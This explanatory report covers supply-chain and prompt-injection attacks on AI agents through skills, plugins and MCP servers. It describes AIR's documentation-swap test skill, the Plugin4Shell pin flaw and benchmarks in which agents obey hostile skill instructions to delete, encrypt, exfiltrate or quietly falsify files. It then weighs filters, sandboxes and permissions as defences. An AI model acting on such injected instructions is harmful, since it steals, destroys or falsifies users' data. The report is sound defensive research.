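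A publisher signs a package by using a private key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. A valid signature means that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. That person could have stolen the key, or the real publisher could have unknowingly signed a release containing malicious code. AWS's normal release process put an attacker's code into the Amazon Q extension, so a signature on that version would have been genuine.

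In a more recent case, according to Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, Cursor's marketplace offered malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for around 11 hours on 29 October 2026, potentially affecting up to 5,000 users. The code tried to install a backdoor that would have given the attackers lasting remote access. A check for Anthropic's signature would have exposed these versions unless the attackers had access to its signing key.

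Pinning fixes a dependency to one reviewed version, usually through a hash, a short string computed from the contents. Any change to the contents gives a different hash. If the installer checks the files it receives against the pinned hash, users get the same files the reviewer read, including any problems the reviewer missed.

Signing, pinning and curation carry over to skills fairly well. SKILL.md is an ordinary file, so a signature or hash covers its prose as well as the scripts beside it. It doesn't cover what an agent does with that prose, or any content the agent retrieves from elsewhere by following it.

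### What skills declare about themselves

A pin protects a user fully only if everything the skill uses is inside the pinned folder. Jia and colleagues measured how often skills use something outside it. They used a tool that extracts dependencies from SKILL.md, first reading the structured fields at the top of the file, then searching the rest for clues such as installation commands, references to other skills and calls to MCP servers.

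The tool treats an installation command as firm evidence of a dependency. A package that the text merely mentions counts as a dependency only if a registry has a package of exactly that name and the surrounding words present it as a requirement. Because many skills share names, the tool compares repositories and file paths to identify which skill a reference means. It sets doubtful cases aside, then repeats the process for each skill and package it has found to follow chains of dependencies.

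Two researchers labelled the dependencies in 500 skills by hand to check the tool's results. The tool found 98% of these dependencies, and 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct. Five existing tools for listing the parts of ordinary software did much worse on packages and could not detect dependencies on other skills or outside services. The sample deliberately included many skills with dependencies, so a larger share of the tool's reports may be false across a full registry, where most skills have none.

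The researchers then ran it on 1,434,046 skills, the 87.4% of SkillsMP's listings that they could download in June 2026. Over 99% had a name and a description, which an agent needs to choose a skill. Only 20.12% stated a version, and 1.40% had a field for declaring dependencies, although 36.60% had dependencies.

The lack of version numbers doesn't prevent pinning, because all these skills came from GitHub, where a user can pin any file to a particular saved state of its repository. A version number also doesn't guarantee that a skill is unchanged, since its author can edit the skill without updating the number. Without version numbers, though, people have no simple way to tell which release they reviewed or whether a warning about version 1.2 applies to their copy.

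The missing dependency lists are the bigger problem. One skill, windows-95-web-designer, declares no packages but refers to three other skills, which lead to 1,938 components, including 1,754 packages. That is an extreme case. The typical skill with dependencies has few indirect ones, but 22.42% of skills with dependencies acquire packages only through other skills. A reviewer who reads just the first SKILL.md would not see those packages.

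Attackers have compromised one of these packages, the JavaScript package axios. 3,413 of the skills depend on it, and all but 68 of those get it through another skill. The researchers found commands in the instructions that install axios without naming a version, so the agent takes whichever version is offered at the time. This doesn't mean that any of the skills installed a malicious release.

Jia and colleagues also found that only 194 skills in the collection were connected to publicly reported malicious skills, 26 of them (13.40%) solely through a dependency. Their paper states that about 13.40% of skills inherit malicious skills this way, which greatly overstates the problem because the percentage applies only to those 194.

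### How a pinned skill can change

In June 2026 the security company AIR published a test in which it changed what a skill did without editing the skill itself. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage for building web pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. It proposed the skill to a repository that held 156 skills and had around 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

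The skill directed the agent to online documentation for setup instructions, at an address that looked like Stitch's but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to Google's real documentation, and the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, as well as those that skills.sh uses. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the documentation with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

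Signing, pinning and curation would not have stopped this skill. Its folder never changed, so a pin would still have matched and a signature would still have been valid. The maintainers of a popular collection had also approved it. The Hacker News still recommends pinning, which is sound general advice but would not have helped here.

The method is well established, and The Hacker News notes that real campaigns have used it for months. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills that fetch content from outside addresses are risky because the content can change after review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's claim that its test skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but nobody has confirmed this independently. AIR counted the email addresses its script sent back, which is better evidence of use than a download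 count. But AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a September post about a separate flaw, says the test "seized control" of those agents, and a script that sends one email address doesn't establish that. AIR was also preparing to sell a managed skill marketplace.

An MCP server can change in the same way. Red Hat (2026), a software company, points out that a plugin can pin a server's address but not what the server returns. The server's owner can alter those responses without changing the repository, so reviewers and automated tests don't detect the difference.

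The model that reads a skill can change as well. The data-theft skills that Liu, Hu and colleagues tested worked more often with some models than with others, and upgrading a model could similarly make such skills work more or less often. The upgrade doesn't change the folder's hash, so pinning won't reveal that the skill needs another review.

Authors can remove some of this uncertainty by including a skill's documentation in its folder instead of linking to it, so that a pin covers that text too. The copy will gradually go out of date, which is presumably why authors link to the original.

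### Skills that turn malicious in an update

Pinning is more useful against the campaign of cloned skills that Zenity Labs uncovered on skills.sh. The attackers added their credential stealer only after the copies had gained installs, so anyone who had already pinned a copy would have stayed on the harmless version. Pinning after that change would have locked in the malicious version.

The number of installs doesn't show how many people the attackers reached. One developer may install a skill on several computers, an automated build may reinstall it on every run, and scanners and registry mirrors also download skills. Anyone who installed a clone while it was harmless and never updated it did not receive the malicious code.

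An attacker can also take over a skill that already has users. AIR claims that hijackers gained control of the repositories of 925 skills in active use, affecting 134,000 agents. These figures are again the company's own. A signature would help if it depended on the original author's key, which a new owner of the repository wouldn't have. A pin would help until the user chose to update, when someone would have to review the new version.

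### Plugin4Shell

A pin works only if the installer checks it. In May 2026, AIR found that four coding agents did not check pins. It named the flaw Plugin4Shell and published it on 17 September. The flaw affects plugins, which are bundles that can contain skills and MCP server settings. A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where each plugin is stored and can pin it to one commit, a saved state of a repository that Git identifies by a 40-character hash.

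In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked what they received. A Git branch, which is a separate line of development, can have almost any name, including one that looks exactly like a commit hash. When the name matched both a branch and a commit, Git used the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the agent would report a normal installation of the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a related flaw involving a different name. The fix is one line of code that compares the commit in the folder with the pin and stops if they differ.

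AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the agent repeated the faulty step, so substituted code could reach people who had already installed the plugin.

The attacker still needed control of the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. Against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the repository also had to be on a service that accepted the misleading branch name. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and any self-hosted Git server allow them. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub cited its rule in response to the disclosure, and the researchers replied that Copilot also supports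 repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's rule protects many users, but it doesn't fix the flaw in Copilot and has no effect on Gemini CLI's version of it.

The vendors have published very little about this. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), an article on a small technology site, compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September. It found no security advisory from any vendor and no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed flaw.

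| Agent | Fixed version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June | AIR says Anthropic confirmed the fix, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes includes a check of plugin commits, and AIR verified it |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no relevant entry in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | AIR says Google confirmed that it is retiring the product |

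Only the Codex fix therefore has public confirmation from its vendor. Someone who uses release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install Claude Code 2.1.179 promptly. GitHub's documentation still describes a pinned Copilot plugin as immune to later changes in its branches, but AIR found that guarantee to be false.

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent, which Help Net Security says was built without this pinning system. Moving removes both the flaw and the pin, so those users need another way to confirm that a plugin hasn't changed since its review.

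AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is hard to accept after the attacks on ClawHub and the flaws in project configuration files, unless the term covers only the system that delivers plugins. AIR demonstrated the attack on all four agents but did not describe attacks on real users. The flaw is in ordinary software, not in the models. Like the faults that Manifold Security found in how agents run Git, it comes from trusting an ambiguous name, and an ordinary patch fixes it.

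### The case for a short list

*The sorry state of skill distribution*, by the software security research and auditing company Trail of Bits, argues for curation. The company's researchers got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. They devised and wrote three of their four test skills in less than an hour. They expect better scanners to help only a little, since an attacker can keep revising a skill until it passes.

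Trail of Bits therefore recommends that organisations choose skills for their employees from sources they know, pin the versions, and control who can add or update them. It strongly discourages public marketplaces for agents in sensitive settings. Companies can already do some of this with Anthropic's products, which let an organisation manage plugins for people who use Claude on the web or in Claude Cowork. Trail of Bits also publishes its own open-source collection.

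The argument fits what is known about real attackers. Two accounts published most of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected. Bulk publishing makes sense when anyone can upload to a registry, but it does little against a company that allows only thirty approved skills.

Curation mainly requires reviewers' time, which Trail of Bits does not discuss. Suppose a careful review takes half an hour, an invented and probably optimistic figure. Reviewing the 53 skills at Churchill's small company would take about 27 hours. ClawHub had at least 67,453 skills, which would take one person working full time about 19 years. Curation is realistic for a company or a small collection, but a large public registry could not review everything this way without far more staff or far fewer skills.

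Each update also needs another review, and until someone does it, users go without the new version, including any security fix. Dependencies add more work. Jia and colleagues found that 30.41% of skills with dependencies lead to a group of skills that refer to one another in a circle, so a reviewer can't properly approve one without reading the others. One such group has 140 skills about Bitcoin. But a few skills are very widely reused. Reviewing the 20 most popular would cover about 14% of all links from one skill to another, which suggests that a shared list of commonly used skills would save many companies from repeating the same work.

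Reviewers also need considerable expertise, because they may have to recognise that suspicious-looking code is legitimate and still notice a weakness in it. Trail of Bits found that the skills Anthropic publishes for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files contain a script that makes an office program load extra compiled code, which the researchers considered about as suspicious as anything a skill could contain. The script is most likely meant to let the program run inside Anthropic's restricted environment. But it will also use an existing file in a temporary folder without checking it, so an attacker who put a file there could get it to run.

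A curated list can also make a bad decision worse by lending a skill the credibility of the rest of the collection, as happened when the maintainers of the 156-skill repository accepted AIR's test skill. A high star count shows that people like a collection, but not how anyone reviews it.

### What registries and standards require

Registries can apply some rules automatically. ClawHub distributes only approved file types and excludes compiled programs and archives. Trail of Bits considers this one of ClawHub's better decisions, because it removes many places to hide code while hardly limiting what a skill can do. By contrast, the scanners on skills.sh have to handle whatever a Git repository contains. Cisco's scanner has an optional strict mode, contributed by Trail of Bits, that rejects files it cannot scan.

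The public skill format doesn't require a signature, version or list of dependencies, all of which a careful reviewer would want. The optional list of tools may be worse than no list in products that don't check it, because a reviewer could mistake it for a limit on which tools the skill can use.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for packaging skills and MCP server settings so that different vendors' agents can use them (Vaughan, 2026, *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*). A shared format would make it easier to write a single tool that checks plugins for every agent. Each agent would still have to do its own checking, since in the Plugin4Shell case four vendors offered the same pin and none enforced it.

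A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. Standard formats for it include SPDX, maintained by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, maintained by OWASP, a foundation for software security. According to Jia and colleagues, these formats don't treat a skill as a component in its own right or record that one skill uses another. They designed an extension that does both and can be converted to and from either format.

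They also want registries to require a manifest for each skill, listing the other skills, packages and services it uses, with a source and version for each. Developers would keep a lockfile, which records the exact versions they used so that other people can install the same ones. Vercel's skill installer has an early form of this, although a user has reported that it drops part of a skill's location when it reads the lockfile back.

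Such a manifest would extend pinning to most of what a skill brings in, and would have caught the unversioned axios commands. It would do less for outside services, because the owner of an MCP server named in the manifest could still change what the server sends to the agent.

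## Can model resistance and sandboxing stop the harm?

A manifest can determine which files an agent receives, but not what the agent does with them. If the weakness lies in the agent, developers should be able to remove most of the danger by training models to refuse harmful instructions and by having agent programs limit what a model can do, whether or not it refuses.

### Plainly harmful and sometimes harmful instructions

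*Skill-Inject* added hostile instructions to 23 normal skills, then gave agents ordinary tasks that used them. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in those companies' own coding agents. Of the 202 pairs of instruction and task, 76 contain an instruction that no agent should follow, such as to delete the user's files or encrypt them for ransom. The other 126 contain instructions that are harmful only in some settings, such as the PowerPoint skill's backup step.

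The table gives results for the plainly harmful instructions. The last column shows how many worked at least once when the researchers tried each in five places in the skill file. The two columns are based on different sets of instructions and different judges, so the gap between them is only approximate.

| Model | Obeyed in a single run | Obeyed in at least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
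| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

Agents obeyed the less obvious instructions more often, at rates ranging from 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Not all of these cases are failures, because an agent that knows nothing about a backup server has little reason to refuse to use it. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with a company policy in the system prompt that either forbade the action or approved it.

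Averaged over three models, agents carried out the instruction 46.8% of the time without a policy, 26.1% when the policy forbade it and 43.1% when the policy approved it. An agent that applied the policies correctly would have had rates of 0% and 100% in the last two cases. Approval slightly lowered the rate, possibly because any mention of security made the models more cautious. An attacker could undo most of the effect of the policy that forbade the instruction by adding one sentence to the skill's description, which raised the rate from 26.1% to 43.7%.

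Moving the harmful part into a script made the attacks more successful, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. The success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for instructions that are harmful only in some settings, and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones.

### Why a skill is a hard case

Most training against prompt injection teaches a model to treat outside text as information. If an email contains an order to forward the user's messages, the model can be suspicious because emails are not supposed to give it orders. Instructions in a skill lack this cue because the agent is supposed to follow them. *Skill-Inject* argues that detecting instructions therefore doesn't help a defence determine whether some of them are bad.

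The model also often lacks the facts it would need to judge, such as who owns a server. In tests where models reviewed skills before installation, they approved 88% to 99% of the unaltered skills and rejected most of the altered ones. But many models still rejected a skill after reading a policy that approved the suspicious instruction.

A model's success against one kind of hostile text is therefore weak evidence that it will resist malicious skills. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that models which resisted all 140 handwritten attacks in a browser still failed when the attack came in a skill file. Skill attacks succeeded in 33.3% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% with GPT-5.4. These averages cover only three attack methods for Sonnet and six for GPT-5.4, out of 54 in the collection, so they don't describe a typical malicious skill.

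### Do newer models resist better?

Developers' own figures suggest that Anthropic's models are getting steadily better at resisting prompt injection. In a test reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, almost the same as for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none of 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Opus 5, according to its system card (the developer's published report on the model's testing). Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

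Even very low success rates matter when an attacker can reach many people. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If a hypothetical 10,000 agents loaded a malicious skill with the same success rate, it would work about 20 times.

The rate for skills is probably higher, and developers' figures vary widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt when the model operated a graphical interface. Additional safeguards reduced that to 57.1%. The system card for GPT-5.2 doesn't separate its results by setting, and Google's system card for Gemini 3 gives only improvements over earlier models.

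*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of later models on skills. The researchers used a coding agent to write 879 attacks on 71 skills and checked the state of the computer after each run to see whether the harm had occurred. In 687 of the attacks, the harmful content is in the skill from the start. The table shows the results for these, including the success rate in runs where the agent used the altered file.

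| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded when the agent used the altered file | Agent explicitly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 41.3% | 37.8% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 62.0% | 20.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 62.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 62.6% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 68.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 81.7% | 0.6% |
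| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 85.6% | 4.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 90.7% | 2.8% |

Some of the apparent resistance is luck, because an agent that never opens the harmful file cannot follow its instructions. GPT-5.5 resisted slightly better than GPT-5.4, but the researchers had used GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 to check that candidate attacks were workable. This may have favoured attacks that suit those two models.

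In the other 192 attacks, the first task does no visible harm but changes the skill's files, and the damage comes when a later task uses the skill. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly refused only 2.1% of these two-session attacks, compared with 25.3% of the simpler ones, and the two-session attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time. Splitting the attack gives the model less reason for suspicion in each session.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) found a similar ranking when the attack was in a code repository. Codex with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 was the most vulnerable, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. In *Poisoned Skills* (2026), text meant to make a model abandon its safety rules worked in 45% of cases on average. It worked about five times as often on the most vulnerable model as on the least vulnerable.

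The choice of model therefore matters a good deal, but a newer or more capable model is not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), another test of prompt injection, found that attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. These figures are better evidence about capability than about age, since GPT-5.4 was safer than the older GPT-5.

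The most recent models still fail against attacks designed with them in mind. *One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, which often inspected added code and rejected it. Two older methods caused the intended harm within two attempts in 44.7% and 12.9% of cases, but a new one did so in 71.8%. On a larger set of tasks, the new method succeeded in 71% to 86% of cases against Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates can't be compared directly with *Skill-Inject*'s original rates, because the attacks and the number of attempts differ, but they suggest that attackers can adapt about as quickly as models improve.

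Resistance can also reduce the number of tasks a model completes. In Ning and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.7 completed 61.4% of tasks with the original skills and 47.6% with the altered ones, probably because it sometimes rejected the useful parts of a skill along with the harmful ones. Most of the other models had much smaller drops. These drops occurred with skills that really were malicious, though, and many users would gladly accept a failed task instead of a theft.

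### A second model that filters the skill

With only a warning in the system prompt, the agent still reads the hostile text and must resist it. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) used a second model, a "guardian", to remove suspicious instructions before the agent read them. One version rewrites all the skills before a session begins, and the other filters each document when the agent asks for it. The researchers tested both with 48 of *Skill-Inject*'s instructions.

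| Model | Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | General security policy in the prompt | 26.6% | 81.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Filtered during the session | 12.9% | 82.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Rewritten beforehand | 7.2% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 52.5% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Filtered during the session | 2.9% | 83.8% |
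| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rewritten beforehand | 5.0% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | None | 12.2% | 72.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Filtered during the session | 2.9% | 66.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Rewritten beforehand | 2.9% | 67.0% |

A warning that named the exact attack reduced its success rate with Sonnet 4.5 only to 23.0%, and no real defender could write such a warning in advance. Filtering worked much better, but the share of tasks completed fell by four to seven percentage points for two of the models. With about 100 tasks per test, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

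The guardian is still a model, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too. On 43 pairs the researchers had selected for being vulnerable, rewording the attacks raised the success rate from 55.8% to 81.4% without a guardian. The rate was 39.5% with skills rewritten beforehand and 18.6% with filtering during the session. The filter also processes each document without access to the user's task, and it doesn't check what the agent does afterwards. It therefore protects the instruction channel but can't ensure that a script with a normal-looking description is safe.

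Ning and colleagues tried a different check, in which a model judged each of the agent's actions before allowing it. The check had trouble catching most attacks without also blocking many harmless actions.

### File and network limits

A sandbox limits which files a program can read or change and which network addresses it can contact. The operating system or a similar program enforces these limits, so text that manipulates the AI tool doesn't weaken them.

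According to *SoK* (2026), a container can confine a skill's scripts, but the skill's instructions take effect in the model's context, where the only boundary is the model's own behaviour. This is true of what the model thinks and writes, but if a hostile instruction leads the agent to run a command inside the sandbox, that command is subject to the same limits as a script. A sandbox therefore also stops attacks through text that need a file or network address outside those limits.

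A sandbox can't stop harm that needs only what the agent is allowed to use. The Nx malware uploaded stolen data to GitHub, which most developers would have to allow. A sandbox also has to contain the whole agent program. Some of the configuration flaws let commands run outside the agent's usual restrictions, so limits on the model's own commands would not have stopped them.

Giving the agent read-only access to its installed skills could stop the two-session attacks that models rarely refused, because the first task couldn't alter a skill for the next one. Skills that legitimately store notes in their own folders would need to store them elsewhere.

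According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code now offers file and network isolation that it lacked when Anthropic introduced skills. They point out that users still can't tell whether a sandbox is tight enough, because a skill doesn't have to state what it needs. *Skill-Inject* recommends tighter limits on what skills can reach, as do Ning and colleagues, but neither measured how many attacks such limits would stop or how many tasks they would cause to fail.

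### Permissions for each skill

A sandbox usually gives every skill in a session the same access. If one skill needs network access to publish a website, a skill that formats tables gets it too. Separate permissions for each skill would avoid this.

*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a permission system modelled on Android's, where an app declares what it needs and the user or system grants it. The agent program would check a skill's permissions each time the skill tried to act. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a stricter version based on capabilities, the remedy that Hardy preferred for the confused deputy. Each capability is a pair, c = (r, ℓ), where r is a kind of resource and ℓ is a level of access to it. A skill with a capability to read files but none for the network could not send anything out, even if its script tried.

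These permissions cover both channels only if the program can tell which skill caused an action. That is easy when the action comes from a script in a skill's folder, but harder when the model has read three skills and then writes its own command, since any of them could have prompted it.

An attacker can also declare every permission the attack needs. A malicious backup skill would request file and network access, as a legitimate one would. *SkillScope* (2026) tries to address this by allowing an action only if the user's current task permits and requires it. A backup skill could then upload files when the user asked for a backup but not when the user asked for a spelling check. Something still has to decide what each task requires, and if a model does this, it can mistakenly allow a harmful action or block work the user wanted.

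### Approval prompts and short-lived credentials

An approval prompt can stop an attack through either channel, because the agent must wait before acting. But it protects only users who understand the request. The ransomware demonstration showed that a prompt to run a Python script doesn't reveal everything the script does.

The usual objection to approval prompts is that people accept them by habit. Even careful users are likely to do this. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The user would see a harmful request about once every five and a half months, after nearly 10,000 harmless ones, and few people would still be reading closely by then.

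The reply is a good argument against relying on frequent prompts, but a weaker one against having any. If a sandbox lets the agent work freely inside one folder, the program needs to ask only when the agent tries to go outside it. A request to contact an unfamiliar server during a slide edit would then stand out. The agent would still have to stop and wait for an answer, which is a real drawback for people who leave it working unattended.

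Short-lived credentials limit the damage after a theft. Instead of a permanent GitHub token, the agent receives one that expires within an hour and works only for one repository. In the Nx attack, this would have reduced the number of private repositories the thieves could later make public. It would do little against an automated attack as fast as the Miasma worm, which could finish long before the token expired. An agent following a hostile instruction could also misuse the token while it is valid. Long tasks may fail partway through if the agent cannot renew its access.

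### Tracking where data came from

Another design labels each piece of data with its source and checks the label before the agent acts. The scanner SCS uses similar labels to predict what a skill might do, but in this design the agent program applies them during the task.

In the simplest form, the agent plans its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the plan is to open the email and summarise it. The email's text can affect the summary but can't add a step that sends a file to someone. A program enforces this limit, so it holds even if the model would follow instructions in the email.

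*Skill-Inject* explains why this defense works poorly for skills. The plan is supposed to come from a trusted source, but a skill is meant to supply steps that the user didn't mention. If the program treats the skill as untrusted data, the agent can't follow it, so the skill is useless. If the program trusts the skill, any harmful step in it enters the plan along with the others.

A compromise would let the skill suggest steps but restrict where private data can go. The program could label a presentation as private and refuse to send its contents, or anything derived from them, to an address that the user or employer hasn't approved. This would work if the labels followed the data through both scripts and the model's context. Someone would have to keep the labels and approved addresses accurate, and each missing approval would interrupt a legitimate task.

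### The limits applied to the presentation skill

The altered PowerPoint skill is a useful case for comparing these limits. The original attack involved an upload, and the researchers later tried a password link. An attacker could also have the skill change a figure on a slide, which Ning and colleagues call output manipulation and include among their 12 kinds of harm. The table shows what each limit could be expected to do in each case.

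| Limit | Script uploads the file | Answer contains a link that leaks a password | Skill changes a figure on a slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network allowlist, a list of permitted addresses | Blocks it, unless the address is on the list | No effect if the user's browser opens the link | No effect |
| File access to this presentation only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Permission for the skill to edit files but not use the network | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
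| Approval prompt | Depends on whether the user understands the script | Usually no prompt appears | Depends on whether the user checks the edit |
| Short-lived credentials | No effect | Helps only if the leaked password expires soon | No effect |
| Tracking of private data | Blocks it if the address is not approved | Blocks it only if the program also checks links in answers | No effect |

Limiting which files the agent can access does not stop these three attacks, because the agent needs the presentation to do its job. The limit would still protect every other file on the computer.

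The presentation skill doesn't need broad access, so it would still be useful under limits like these, and the same may be true of most other skills. Jia and colleagues' counts of dependencies suggest that more than half of skills need neither outside services nor software packages, although their tool would miss a script that contacts a server if SKILL.md doesn't mention it.

The objection is stronger for coding agents, which have to install packages, run tests and sometimes publish the results, but even they rarely need all their access at the same time. A developer could let the agent download packages in a container without any secrets, then disconnect the network before giving it access to private files. Stealing a file over the network requires access to the file and the network at once. This separation takes more effort to set up, and it won't work for an email assistant, which needs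 both at once.

An agent with access to the presentation can falsify it, however narrow that access is. The user can't assume that a completed task means nothing went wrong. In Ning and colleagues' tests, the user's task succeeded in 48.1% of the runs in which an attack with a fixed payload also succeeded. A program could compare the old and new files and list every slide that changed, which would expose an edit to a slide the user hadn't mentioned. But if the false figure is on the slide that the user asked the agent to change, only someone who knows the right figure will notice.
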